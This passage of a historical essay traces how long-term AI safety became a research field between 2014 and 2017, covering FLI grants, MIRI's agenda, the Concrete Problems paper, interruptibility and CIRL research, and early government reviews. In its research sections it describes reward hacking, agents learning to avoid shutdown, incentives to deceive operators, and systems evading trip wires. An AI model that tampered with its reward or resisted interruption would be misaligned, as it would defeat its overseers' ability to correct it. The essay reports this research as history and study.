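### Musk's $10 million

Within two weeks of the conference, Musk promised $10 million for research grants. CSER (2015) announced on 15 January that FLI would run the programme and that researchers anywhere in the world could apply. Most of the money was to go to technical work on AI, and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy.

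FLI used the headings from the priorities document in its call for proposals. Computer scientists could apply to work on verification, validity, security or control, and other researchers could apply to work on subjects such as liability, autonomous weapons and the future of jobs. FLI also offered money for summer schools for graduate students, short courses for journalists and policymakers, and new centres to study AI policy.

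About 300 teams applied at short notice and asked for a total of nearly $100 million, about thirty times what Farquhar estimated the whole field spent on long-term safety in 2015. The applications are weak evidence of what the applicants believed, because a specialist in software verification or labour economics could request the average amount, about $330,000, without thinking much about superintelligence.

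On 1 July, FLI chose 37 teams to share about $7 million over three years, after what *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) called a "grueling expert review". Most of the teams planned to start by September. About one applicant in eight succeeded, compared with one in five at NSF's computing directorate, and the winners received about 7 per cent of the money that all the applicants had requested.

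FLI had intended to spend about $6 million in this round. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Open Philanthropy followed the review closely, decided that there were more good proposals than FLI could afford, and added $1,186,000. This suggests that in 2015 a lack of money was a bigger constraint than a lack of ideas, at least for this first set of proposals.

The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint centre between FHI and CSER that would study the strategic and political problems of powerful AI. The University of Oxford's announcement, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), valued the award at £1 million and said it would make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI.

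MIRI received about $300,000 directly and had a share in a few joint projects. AI Impacts received $49,310, enough to employ one part-time researcher for a year (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). Together with Bostrom's award, these made up about a quarter of the money. Most of the rest went to researchers who had mainly worked on other things. The average for the 36 awards other than Bostrom's was about $150,000.

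Several of the projects were about machines that already existed or soon would. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) mentioned one on learning people's preferences from their body language, one on a system that explains its decisions, and one on keeping intelligent weapons under human control. Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, both won grants. They discussed the programme with Tegmark on American public radio, so listeners heard about AI safety from senior computer scientists as well as from a physicist.

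The people who ran the programme and the people who benefited from it knew each other well. Dewey had worked at FHI and helped to draft the research priorities. He was closely involved in administering the grants, and FHI shared the largest one. Musk advised CSER, which shared the same grant, and Tallinn had helped to found both CSER and FLI. There is no evidence that any of this affected the reviewers' decisions. With so few people in the field, FLI would have had trouble finding knowledgeable organisers without such connections.

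The projects were about halfway through when Open Philanthropy reviewed them in *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), too early to judge most of the research. Some of the money had already had visible effects. AI Impacts helped run the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers during the year its grant covered. Dewey, one of the few people with experience of giving Musk's money away, moved to Open Philanthropy and, according to the same review, became its programme officer for risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had added to Musk's money, and it soon became a much larger funder than he had been.

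### Did the famous names put researchers off?

Some people thought that Musk, Hawking and Gates harmed the subject. None of them was an AI researcher, and their warnings were dramatic and had little technical detail. A researcher who might have listened to a colleague could easily have become more hostile after a year of celebrity headlines. In the abstract for his 2015 Cambridge lecture, reproduced in Krakovna (2015), *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, Russell acknowledged that the news was full of "dire warnings" from these three men and that some mainstream AI researchers dismissed them.

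Krueger saw the same annoyance in Montreal, but annoyance doesn't show that publicity turned researchers against the subject. Showing that would have required asking the same people for their views before and after 2014, and nobody did. Most of Krueger's labmates had ignored the question before the headlines, so they had no settled opinion that publicity could harden.

Krueger thought the publicity did more good than harm. Burden and colleagues also thought the attention *Superintelligence* received may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding, and the book's reception had helped change Karnofsky's mind.

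The effect of Musk's publicity also cannot be separated from that of his money. He alarmed newspaper readers in October and paid for 37 research teams the following July, and a researcher who disliked his speeches could still apply for a grant. FLI's organisers seem to have seen the danger in relying on famous outsiders. They let Musk speak at the conference but kept journalists away, and they let Russell and other computer scientists set out the research.

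Some researchers still felt they had to be careful two years later. In January 2017, FLI held a second conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) describes one of the best-received talks there, which was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. The speaker mentioned a postdoctoral researcher who had pursued his interest in secret because he was afraid of what his professor would think.

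## How did it become a subject for machine learning papers?

From the summer of 2016, researchers could publish work on long-term safety as ordinary machine learning research. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", written by six researchers, three of them from Google, and released that June, described the problem using an imaginary office-cleaning robot and proposed small experiments for each part of it. Eighteen months earlier, MIRI had taken a different approach, looking for mathematics that would apply to any highly intelligent machine.

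### MIRI's mathematical agenda

Russell complained in early 2014 that the subject had no framework. MIRI offered one that December, when Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described six research topics in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. They wanted to know how to build a system that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, how to state good goals formally, and how to make the system help its programmers correct the mistakes any first version will contain.

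One of their examples was a 2002 experiment in which a program used simulated evolution to design a circuit that would oscillate at a steady rate. The program turned tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that this would never have happened in a computer simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. They concluded that testing could not justify confidence in a machine cleverer than its makers, and that for such a machine the theory had to come before the application.

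They used the history of computer chess to explain what they meant by theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, searching the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who knows the ideal can say what a practical shortcut is supposed to approximate. Nobody could yet say what a practical shortcut to general intelligence was supposed to approximate.

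Decision theory, one of the six topics, shows how abstract the work was. A program is supposed to work out what would happen if it took each action, then choose the best. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If the opponent is an exact copy, the two programs will always make the same choice, so they do better by cooperating. A program using the standard method still betrays, because it calculates the effect of changing its own choice while the copy's stays the same. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a general rule for working out what would happen if a program made choices it will not make, and no satisfactory one existed.

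They deliberately avoided subjects that many people already worked on, such as program verification, and preferred problems that ordinary AI research might never solve. This is a sensible rule for a small charity that wants its money to make a difference, but it meant that few people in machine learning had a reason to read the results. A theory of how a program should play games against exact copies of itself was no use to someone training a neural network to recognise speech.

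### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) began with the methods that machine learning researchers were already using. Amodei and his co-author Steinhardt had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013 about whether safety required formal proof. Another co-author, Paul Christiano, had a 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system. It argued that discussing them did not require superintelligence, and that bringing it in could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". The paper also cited the circuit that became a radio. It presented this as one of many cases in which a program had satisfied its formal objective in a way the designer did not intend, and so as a sign that researchers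 could study the problem by experiment.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls its first problem avoiding negative side effects. In its example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but an office contains too many fragile things to list. Bostrom's paperclip story is about the same fault, since a goal that mentions only one thing leaves the machine indifferent to everything else.

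An obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for any difference between the room's present and original states. The robot would then resist every change, including those made by people. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

Amodei and colleagues also wanted the robot to avoid positions where it could easily do damage. For example, it should not take a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. This is a household version of the worry that AI systems will tend to acquire power. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising "empowerment", which measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of actions can determine its future situation. The measure has an obvious flaw, because a button that cuts off electricity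 to a million homes counts as only one bit if the robot can only press it or not press it. But other researchers could try to improve a flawed formula, and the general argument about power had not given them anything to improve.

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the designer wanted. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can disable its own vision. If the designer notices that clean offices use more bleach and rewards the robot for using it, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. In the long-term version, a capable system takes control of whatever calculates its reward. If a person supplies the reward, the system could gain reward by coercing or harming that person. Amodei and colleagues suggested testing programs in simulated worlds where they can distort their own perceptions, to see whether they still do the real job.

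Scalable oversight is a problem because careful human judgment takes a lot of time. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones, and nobody wants it to ask about every object it finds. It therefore has to learn mostly from signals that are easy to measure, such as whether any dirt is visible, with an occasional thorough check. The problem would be harder with a far more capable system, because people might be unable to judge its work even with plenty of time. Researchers could study a simple version by training a program to play Atari games while telling it the true score only a few times.

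Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without causing serious harm. A cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The long-term worry is that a powerful system might make a mistake so large that nobody gets a chance to learn from it.

The remaining problem is robustness to distributional shift, meaning a change between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which it works. A robot trained in factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pet with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that often does well in the new conditions and can detect when it is doing badly. Speech recognition programs trained on clear recordings transcribed noisy speech poorly and were often highly confident in their mistakes. Yudkowsky doubted that tests could show a superintelligence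 to be safe because of the same gap between training and use.

Machine learning researchers had already written a good deal about safe exploration and distributional shift, and much less about side effects and reward hacking. *Concrete Problems* was therefore partly a new label for existing work. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called all five of the paper's problems "minor issues today", though important for future systems.

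MIRI was already moving in the same direction. In July, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda of eight topics closer to machine learning, which would take up about half of its researchers' time. MIRI explained that its older agenda started with the long-term problems that people understood least, while Amodei and colleagues started with those "most applicable to systems today", because these were the easiest to connect with existing research. So MIRI, which had more reason than anyone to object if the long-term concern had been lost, accepted that the cleaning robot stood for it.

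### Safely interruptible agents

Two other papers from 2016 addressed the problem of correcting AI systems, which Amodei and colleagues had mentioned only briefly. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and MIRI, examined how to stop a learning system repeatedly without teaching it to avoid being stopped. According to FHI, they presented the work in New York that June at UAI, a leading machine learning conference.

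"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, so it should go outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, and it earns nothing. Its average reward outside falls to 0.5 at most, so it learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns changed what it learned to do.

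Orseau and Armstrong's solution was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of something that happens to it in the world. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run value of taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward just received, r, plus the value of the next situation, s′, multiplied by a discount factor γ:

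- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best action available next.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), the value of the action the robot actually takes next.

If a person forces the robot to do something else next, the forced action enters Sarsa's estimates but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under certain conditions, a robot using Q-learning eventually acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prevent interruptions. They also showed that a simple change gives Sarsa the same property.

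One awkward condition is that the robot must keep exploring, so early in training a press of the button must sometimes have no effect. The chance that it works rises towards certainty only over time. Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the designer had already chosen the right reward, so they did not address the mistake in Wiener's bottle factory.

They extended the proof to an ideal learner that behaves optimally in a very wide class of environments, and offered this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent system would resist shutdown. No computer could run that learner. The proof shows that high intelligence and tolerance of interruption can go together, but it is little evidence about whether they will in the systems companies build. Fitting an off switch is easy, but it is hard to train a system that does not learn to avoid it. Some newspapers missed this distinction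 and described the work as Google's "big red button".

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Russell's group at Berkeley worked on how to give machines the right goals. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from a method in which a machine watches a person and infers what reward the person is pursuing. The paper identifies two faults in using this method to set a robot's goals. A robot that watches someone make coffee might learn to want coffee itself. And a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heat.

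They therefore described the situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot has to learn it during the game, and the human has a reason to teach it.

In one example, a human makes two items, which can be two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples. A robot that started with no idea of θ learns only that it is below 0.5, uses the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that understands this as a sign that she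 has no strong preference makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues opened with Wiener's warning about the purposes people give machines. Their next paragraph cited Bostrom on the long-term future of AI and also mentioned self-driving cars and personal assistants, so the work had both a long-term and a near-term justification. Their idea also applies to the shutdown button, since a robot that is unsure what people want can treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is doing something wrong. However, the calculations remain very hard except in small examples, and Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems were still a long way off.

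### DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley

By 2016 a few organizations could employ people to do this work. When Google bought DeepMind in early 2014, the press reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of the technology. Google did not publish the members' names, so outsiders could not judge whether the board had any influence. DeepMind's safety research was more visible. Orseau's paper came out in 2016, and by the end of that year DeepMind had a small team of safety researchers, most of whom had recently joined.

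Sam Altman, Elon Musk and their co-founders announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Its backers pledged $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Very little of the money went to safety at first. John Schulman of OpenAI co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, but at the end of 2016 OpenAI still had fewer people working on safety than DeepMind. Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey 2017) described the grant as an active partnership in which the two organisations would pool talent and resources.

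Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in August 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy over five years. That is about $1.1 million a year, close to Farquhar's estimate of spending on technical safety work at all universities in 2016. The centre also had researchers at other universities. Dewey described the needs of a new academic field as a set of "chickens and eggs", because professors must be able to take students, students must want to work on the subject, and both need somewhere to meet. In 2017 Open Philanthropy also made a large grant to Bengio and his colleagues in Montreal, and it planned fellowships for doctoral students.

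Researchers discussed the subject mostly at workshops within existing conferences. In December 2015 the NIPS conference included a symposium called "Algorithms Among Us", where Percy Liang of Stanford spoke about how hard it is to specify what an AI system should do. ICML held a workshop in 2016 called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". Neither title mentions superintelligence, so a student could attend either event without having to justify it to a sceptical supervisor.

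Many researchers still wanted to keep the long-term question out of public discussion. In *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) said she had watched four AI symposia organised by the White House that summer, and recalled that researchers often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues.

### Did the new version leave out the hardest part?

A sceptic could say that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made the subject respectable by leaving out its most worrying parts. MIRI's topic-by-topic comparison gives this some support. None of the paper's five problems corresponds to MIRI's work on how a system should reason about successors more intelligent than itself. Nor does any correspond to the question, on MIRI's newer agenda, of how to remove a system's incentives to deceive its operators and compete with them for resources.

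A remedy that works on a simple system may also fail on a more capable one, and an experiment on a cleaning robot would not reveal that failure. Amodei and colleagues suggested "trip wires", weaknesses that the designer deliberately leaves in a system to catch it if it tries to cheat. They admitted that a sufficiently capable system might recognize the trip wire and cheat in some other way.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suited the researchers' employers, because it treated the danger as a set of engineering faults that companies could fix while they kept building more capable systems. The paper warned that even small accidents could cause "a justified loss of trust in automated systems", which would be bad for business as well as for the public. But there is no sign that Google or OpenAI chose the problems. Amodei and Steinhardt had expressed similar doubts about MIRI's approach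 in 2013, when both were junior academics.

Amodei defended the approach in a July 2017 conversation with the blogger jefftk, summarised in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017). He thought safety research should be valuable as ordinary machine learning, even to people who did not care about the long term. Researchers could then test their ideas and find out when they were wrong, which would make the work more likely to be useful later. jefftk asked whether companies would do such work anyway, since they also want systems to follow instructions. Amodei replied that companies would tend to do too little of it because its benefits were greater in the long run than in the short run.

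This approach was also more likely to attract researchers, who needed publications. Dewey said in 2017 that finding common ground with AI researchers had been easier than Open Philanthropy expected, though he was describing his own grant programme. Later writers kept using the list. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the paper it came from a "landmark paper", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) grouped accidents under its headings, though it noted that a later survey had defined safety more broadly.

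Amodei's example of useful work was a 2017 study by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a program attempting a task and asked which was better. A second program learned to predict the answers, so the researchers needed to ask people only about the cases where its predictions were least certain. The method was a practical step towards scalable oversight. It also served companies' interests, because they later used versions of it to train chatbots. It still relies on people being able to tell which of two results is better, which becomes harder as systems become more capable.

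## What did the first government reviews do about it?

Governments began to review AI as a whole in 2016. Most of the early reviews mentioned long-term safety, and American officials put it in a national research plan. None of the reviews provided money for it or put anyone in charge of it, although one asked a committee of officials to watch for signs of human-level AI.

### The White House workshops

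In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, announced public workshops on AI. It co-hosted five with universities and scientific societies between 24 May and 7 July. They covered law, social good, emerging uses, safety and control, and the economy, and more than 2,000 people attended in person. The office also asked the public for comments and received 161 responses, including one from MIRI, which discussed the outcome in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

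The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, published the results on 12 October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The subcommittee that wrote the report represented 20 departments and agencies, including the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and NSF, as well as the president's staff. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, noted in his review of the report (2016) that the council had consulted widely.

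The workshop on safety and control, held with Carnegie Mellon University, took place in Pittsburgh on 28 June. Amodei spoke there the same month he and his colleagues released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and several other speakers referred to the paper. Less than four months after the paper's release, the council reprinted the paper's list of problems, which used the cleaning robot as an example. The paper gave the White House a way to discuss badly chosen goals without mentioning superintelligence.

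The council summed up these problems as the challenge of giving machines common sense. That description fits a robot that does not know water is dangerous near electricity, but it fits reward hacking less well, because a very capable system might understand exactly what its designers wanted and still pursue the reward they had given it.

Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, told the workshop that extensive testing was the best available protection, because nobody could see how the programs reached their answers. He said developers should list the possible bad outcomes and write tests for each. The council's example shows how hard it is to make such a list. A program for captioning photographs had done well in tests, but it labelled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people as gorillas. Testers could have caught this if they had thought to check faces separately.

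Other speakers wanted the AI field to learn from the engineers who build aircraft, bridges and power plants. The council agreed and recommended that AI and safety professionals work together towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". It addressed this to the professionals and their societies, so no federal agency received a task or a budget.

### "Little impact on current policy"

The council covered human-level AI when it described the state of the technology, but left it out of its later discussion of safety and control. It explained the idea of an intelligence explosion and mentioned that people might lose control of their destiny or even become extinct. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

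The council thought the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not fears about long-term risks were justified. It thought the best way to prepare was to work on existing security, privacy and safety risks while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. It also accepted that prudence required some attention to harmful superintelligence.

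This is right for many policies. A government that trains safety engineers or funds better testing methods helps with both kinds of risk. But some policies are worth having only if the long-term fears might be justified. For example, a method of containing a system that tries to escape is unnecessary if the only systems are spam filters and driverless cars. An official choosing between two research proposals could also take the council's conclusion as a reason to reject the one about superintelligence.

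The council's view of timing did not fit all of its evidence. In its covering letter, it called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, and it agreed with what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts that such AI was at least decades away. It also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which half the respondents gave at least a 50 per cent chance by 2040. If a respondent gave exactly 50 per cent and spread it evenly over the 24 years from 2016, the chance within 20 years would be about 40 per cent. The council had reason to discount the survey because past forecasts had a poor record, but it could have told readers that experts disagreed about the next 20 years as well as about the exact date.

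The council's most useful long-term proposals concerned monitoring. It wanted its AI subcommittee to report regularly to senior officials on progress towards milestones, and the government to monitor other countries' progress towards them. It asked companies that expected to reach a milestone soon to warn officials. It also noted that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive, which would make progress harder to follow.

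Researchers at the workshops had suggested milestones to look for. One was a robot that could do the full range of housework as well as a person. Another was a single method that could replace several specialised ones. The most common suggestion was transfer learning, in which a program uses what it has learned from one task to learn another faster. For example, a program trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

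This monitoring was cheap, restricted nobody's research and would have given a later government some warning. But the council let the subcommittee decide when to tell the public anything, so outsiders could not easily check whether anyone was doing the monitoring.

### Two sentences in the research plan

The National Science and Technology Council also released a plan for federal research, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The fourth of its seven priorities is the safety and security of AI systems. One problem under that heading is "goal misspecification", the fault in Wiener's bottle factory.

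Under the same priority is a two-sentence passage on long-term safety. The first sentence raises the possibility that AI systems will substantially rewrite their own software. The second calls for research on:

- systems that monitor themselves, to check that their behaviour still fits their designers' original goals
- ways of confining a system while people evaluate it
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want
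- sets of values that a system provably cannot change when it modifies itself.

These subjects come from the small literature on long-term safety. In the plan, the council cited Russell and colleagues' research priorities, *Concrete Problems*, an article by Dietterich and Horvitz, and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from AGI that Yampolskiy co-wrote. The field-building of the previous two years had therefore produced research that officials could cite, as well as people they could invite.

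Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA and a former FHI scholar, co-chaired the task force behind the plan and already knew the subject. He may well have been responsible for the passage, but that is a guess, because the task force listed its contributors as a group. The other co-chair, Lynne Parker, headed the NSF division that included the Robust Intelligence programme, and DARPA also had a member on the task force.

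In early 2014, Russell thought it unlikely that either agency would pay for such research. Less than three years later, officials from both had helped to name it in a federal plan as research the government should fund, and professors could cite that plan in grant applications.

The plan did not say how much money should go to long-term safety or which agency should spend it. The council's two recommendations were to develop a framework for carrying out the plan and to study the supply of AI researchers. The task force wanted the government to concentrate on research that industry would neglect because the benefits went to everybody. Research to prevent a worldwide catastrophe is an extreme case of this, so the argument would have supported a stronger recommendation on long-term safety.

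### The House of Commons inquiry

In Britain, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. According to the committee's report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the government was unable to produce one, so the committee opened an inquiry in March 2016. It received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind.

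The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records that MPs asked about long-term AI safety at the start of their first session, on 24 May. Nicola Blackwood, the chair, cited Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". Nick Jennings, a computer scientist from a Royal Society working group, replied that general AI was "an extremely long way away". Jennings had until recently been a government chief scientific adviser, so ministers who asked about the subject had probably heard something similar.

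The conversation later turned to *Terminator*, *Star Trek* and Asimov's laws of robotics. Blackwood ended the first panel by asking to draw the meeting back "from the apocalyptic abyss". Her joke was friendly, but the exchange shows that MPs interested in loss of control still had little except fiction to draw on when discussing it.

On the next panel, Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI told the committee that the average expert in several surveys put a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI somewhere between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance in the 2020s. He admitted that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it. He also told MPs that Britain led the world in research on the long-term effects, and that he knew of no academic centres elsewhere comparable to those at Oxford and Cambridge.

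Cotton-Barratt wanted any rules for existing technology to keep working if AI became far more capable, because early arrangements tend to last. For example, a rule requiring doctors to check every diagnosis a program makes protects patients only while doctors can tell when the program is wrong. He did not ask for a law on superintelligence. He thought it was too early for definitive answers and said legislators should not try to create them.

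Four organisations concerned with the long term had also sent joint written evidence: FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project, a policy group with close links to FHI. Anyone could write to the committee. Another submission came from Transpolitica, a small futurist group whose consultant had set out his views in *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (Karran, 2016). The committee borrowed his working definition of AI as software "that specializes in a single area or task", which covered only narrow AI.

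In its report of 12 October, the committee acknowledged a continuing debate about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible. It quoted Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek's warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines could be "our worst mistake ever". On safety, it mentioned *Concrete Problems* and Orseau and Armstrong's work, which it knew from a BBC story about a "kill switch". It gave much more space to verification, transparency, bias and privacy, and cited Cotton-Barratt on the difficulty of explaining AlphaGo's moves and on the handling of medical data. The Oxford Martin School (2016), which housed FHI, singled out transparency, lack of bias and accountability when it announced its researchers' contribution.

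MPs were more critical of the government than of AI. In its first written evidence, the government listed experts, academies and the data protection regulator as taking part in discussions of AI's wider effects, but did not include itself. When the committee asked for clarification, the government said it did have a role in managing any risks that arose. The committee wanted a permanent commission on AI to identify principles for the technology, advise the government and encourage public debate. The commission would have been an obvious body to consider long-term safety, although its proposed duties covered AI in general.

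### JASON, the European Parliament and the United Nations

JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise American defence and intelligence agencies, reviewed AI for the Defense Department in January 2017. It was much more dismissive than the White House, reporting that most computer scientists considered claims of an existential threat to be uninformed at best, and that AGI was a small area of research with more publicity than results. It advised the department to spend only modestly on AGI. It also warned that engineers did not know how to verify systems based on deep learning, which was a serious problem for their use in weapons.

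JASON was probably wrong about its colleagues' views. Most of the machine learning researchers who answered Grace et al.'s survey half a year earlier had accepted that the problem was important, but JASON could not have used the results because they were not public until later in 2017. Its advice on AGI spending was not quite advice against safety research, but if almost nobody at the department was working on AGI, hardly anyone there was likely to study how to control it.

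The European Parliament weakened a warning about long-term AI risk while drafting a resolution on civil law and robots. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, led the work. Her draft of May 2016 warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and threaten humanity's ability to control it and to survive. The version Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017 kept only the statement that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Most of the resolution concerned liability for damage, safety standards and jobs. Parliament also asked the European Commission to consider an EU agency for robotics and AI, but the Commission did not have to agree.

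Tegmark and Bostrom had presented the argument at the United Nations headquarters in New York in October 2015. Georgia's diplomatic mission organised the meeting with UNICRI, the UN's research institute on crime and justice. It was an informal briefing, so no government had to take a position afterwards. UNICRI later established a centre for AI and robotics in The Hague.

Formal diplomacy remained focused on weapons. In December 2016 the countries in the conventional weapons treaty agreed to replace their informal talks on autonomous weapons with an official group of experts. The American report of that October listed privacy, the safety of autonomous vehicles and long-term employment as the other AI issues that the State Department expected to watch, but it did not list loss of control.

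### What followed

The White House report came out 100 days before President Obama left office. His staff published the promised study of AI and jobs in December, but a new administration inherited the rest of the recommendations. In 2018 the new administration asked for comments on the research plan, and AAAI (2018) responded to each of the plan's priorities. The updated *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) kept safety and security as a priority. It accompanied a presidential order whose first instruction to agencies was to prioritize AI research in their budgets. NSF did not open a grant programme specifically for the safety of learning systems until 2023, and Open Philanthropy helped fund it.

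Within ten days of the report, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, wrote to the Commons committee about the proposed commission. The government replied on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. It never set up the commission. Instead, in November 2017 it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which worked mainly on near-term issues.

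| Review | Long-term risk mentioned | Money for long-term safety | Responsible body | Result within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN briefing, October 2015 | Yes, by the speakers | None | None | UNICRI centre in The Hague |
| National Science and Technology Council, policy report | Yes, but with "little impact" on policy | None | AI subcommittee, to monitor milestones | Study of AI and jobs |
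| National Science and Technology Council, research plan | Yes, with four research topics | None specified | None | Request for comments on an update |
| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | Yes, briefly | None | Proposed a commission on AI | No commission; data ethics centre announced |
| JASON | Yes, dismissively | None; advised modest spending on AGI | None | No known programme on long-term safety |
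| European Parliament | Yes, in one clause | None | Proposed an EU agency | No agency; Commission appointed an expert group on AI |

The results in the last column came after the reviews, but the reviews did not necessarily cause them. Governments were becoming much more interested in AI for economic and military reasons, and might have set up most of these bodies anyway. The early reviews showed that access to officials was no longer the main obstacle for people worried about long-term safety. Within about a year, these people had addressed diplomats, given evidence to MPs, spoken at a White House workshop and had their papers cited in a federal plan. But they were still asking officials to act on a danger that Jennings, JASON and the White House all described as remote.

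Some of these gaps have since narrowed. In November 2023 the British government set up a permanent AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, whose staff test leading models for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among them. In late 2026 the largest remaining gap is in legal powers outside the EU. Britain has no general law that lets its institute demand a model for testing or block its release. California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI, but the US Congress has not passed a general one, so federal officials still depend largely on companies' cooperation.

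## Was attention low because of institutions or because of the evidence?

Before about 2012, researchers had good reasons to treat long-term AI safety as a low priority, but much weaker reasons to give it almost no attention. Reputation, careers and funding better explain why it got so little. After 2012, the evidence changed faster than researchers' behaviour, until a few organisers gave them a respectable way to work on the subject.

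### Why low attention might have been right

In 2009, someone could have defended the neglect of long-term AI safety by pointing out that experts had been wrongly predicting human-level AI for half a century. Researchers had no such machine to experiment on and didn't know what kind of program it would be, so safety methods invented in advance might not fit it. A defender could also have argued that ordinary research might produce the necessary tools anyway. For example, Russell and Andrew Ng published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, long before Russell's group proposed using the method to teach machines what people value.

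In 2015, Open Philanthropy listed some of the best reasons to doubt the risks, although it thought they were worth preparing for. A machine with a badly chosen goal might harm nobody, because it could change its own reward setting to the maximum and stop there. Progress might also be slow around the human level, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from competing with the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. If general ability improved at that pace, researchers would have years to study systems roughly as capable as themselves.

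These are good arguments against a large research programme in 2009, but they are less convincing as reasons for having only about ten full-time researchers in 2015. At $300,000 a person, the rate Farquhar used for companies, ten more researchers would have cost $3 million a year, or less than 0.3 per cent of what the US government spent on unclassified AI research.

### Brooks, Ng and LeCun

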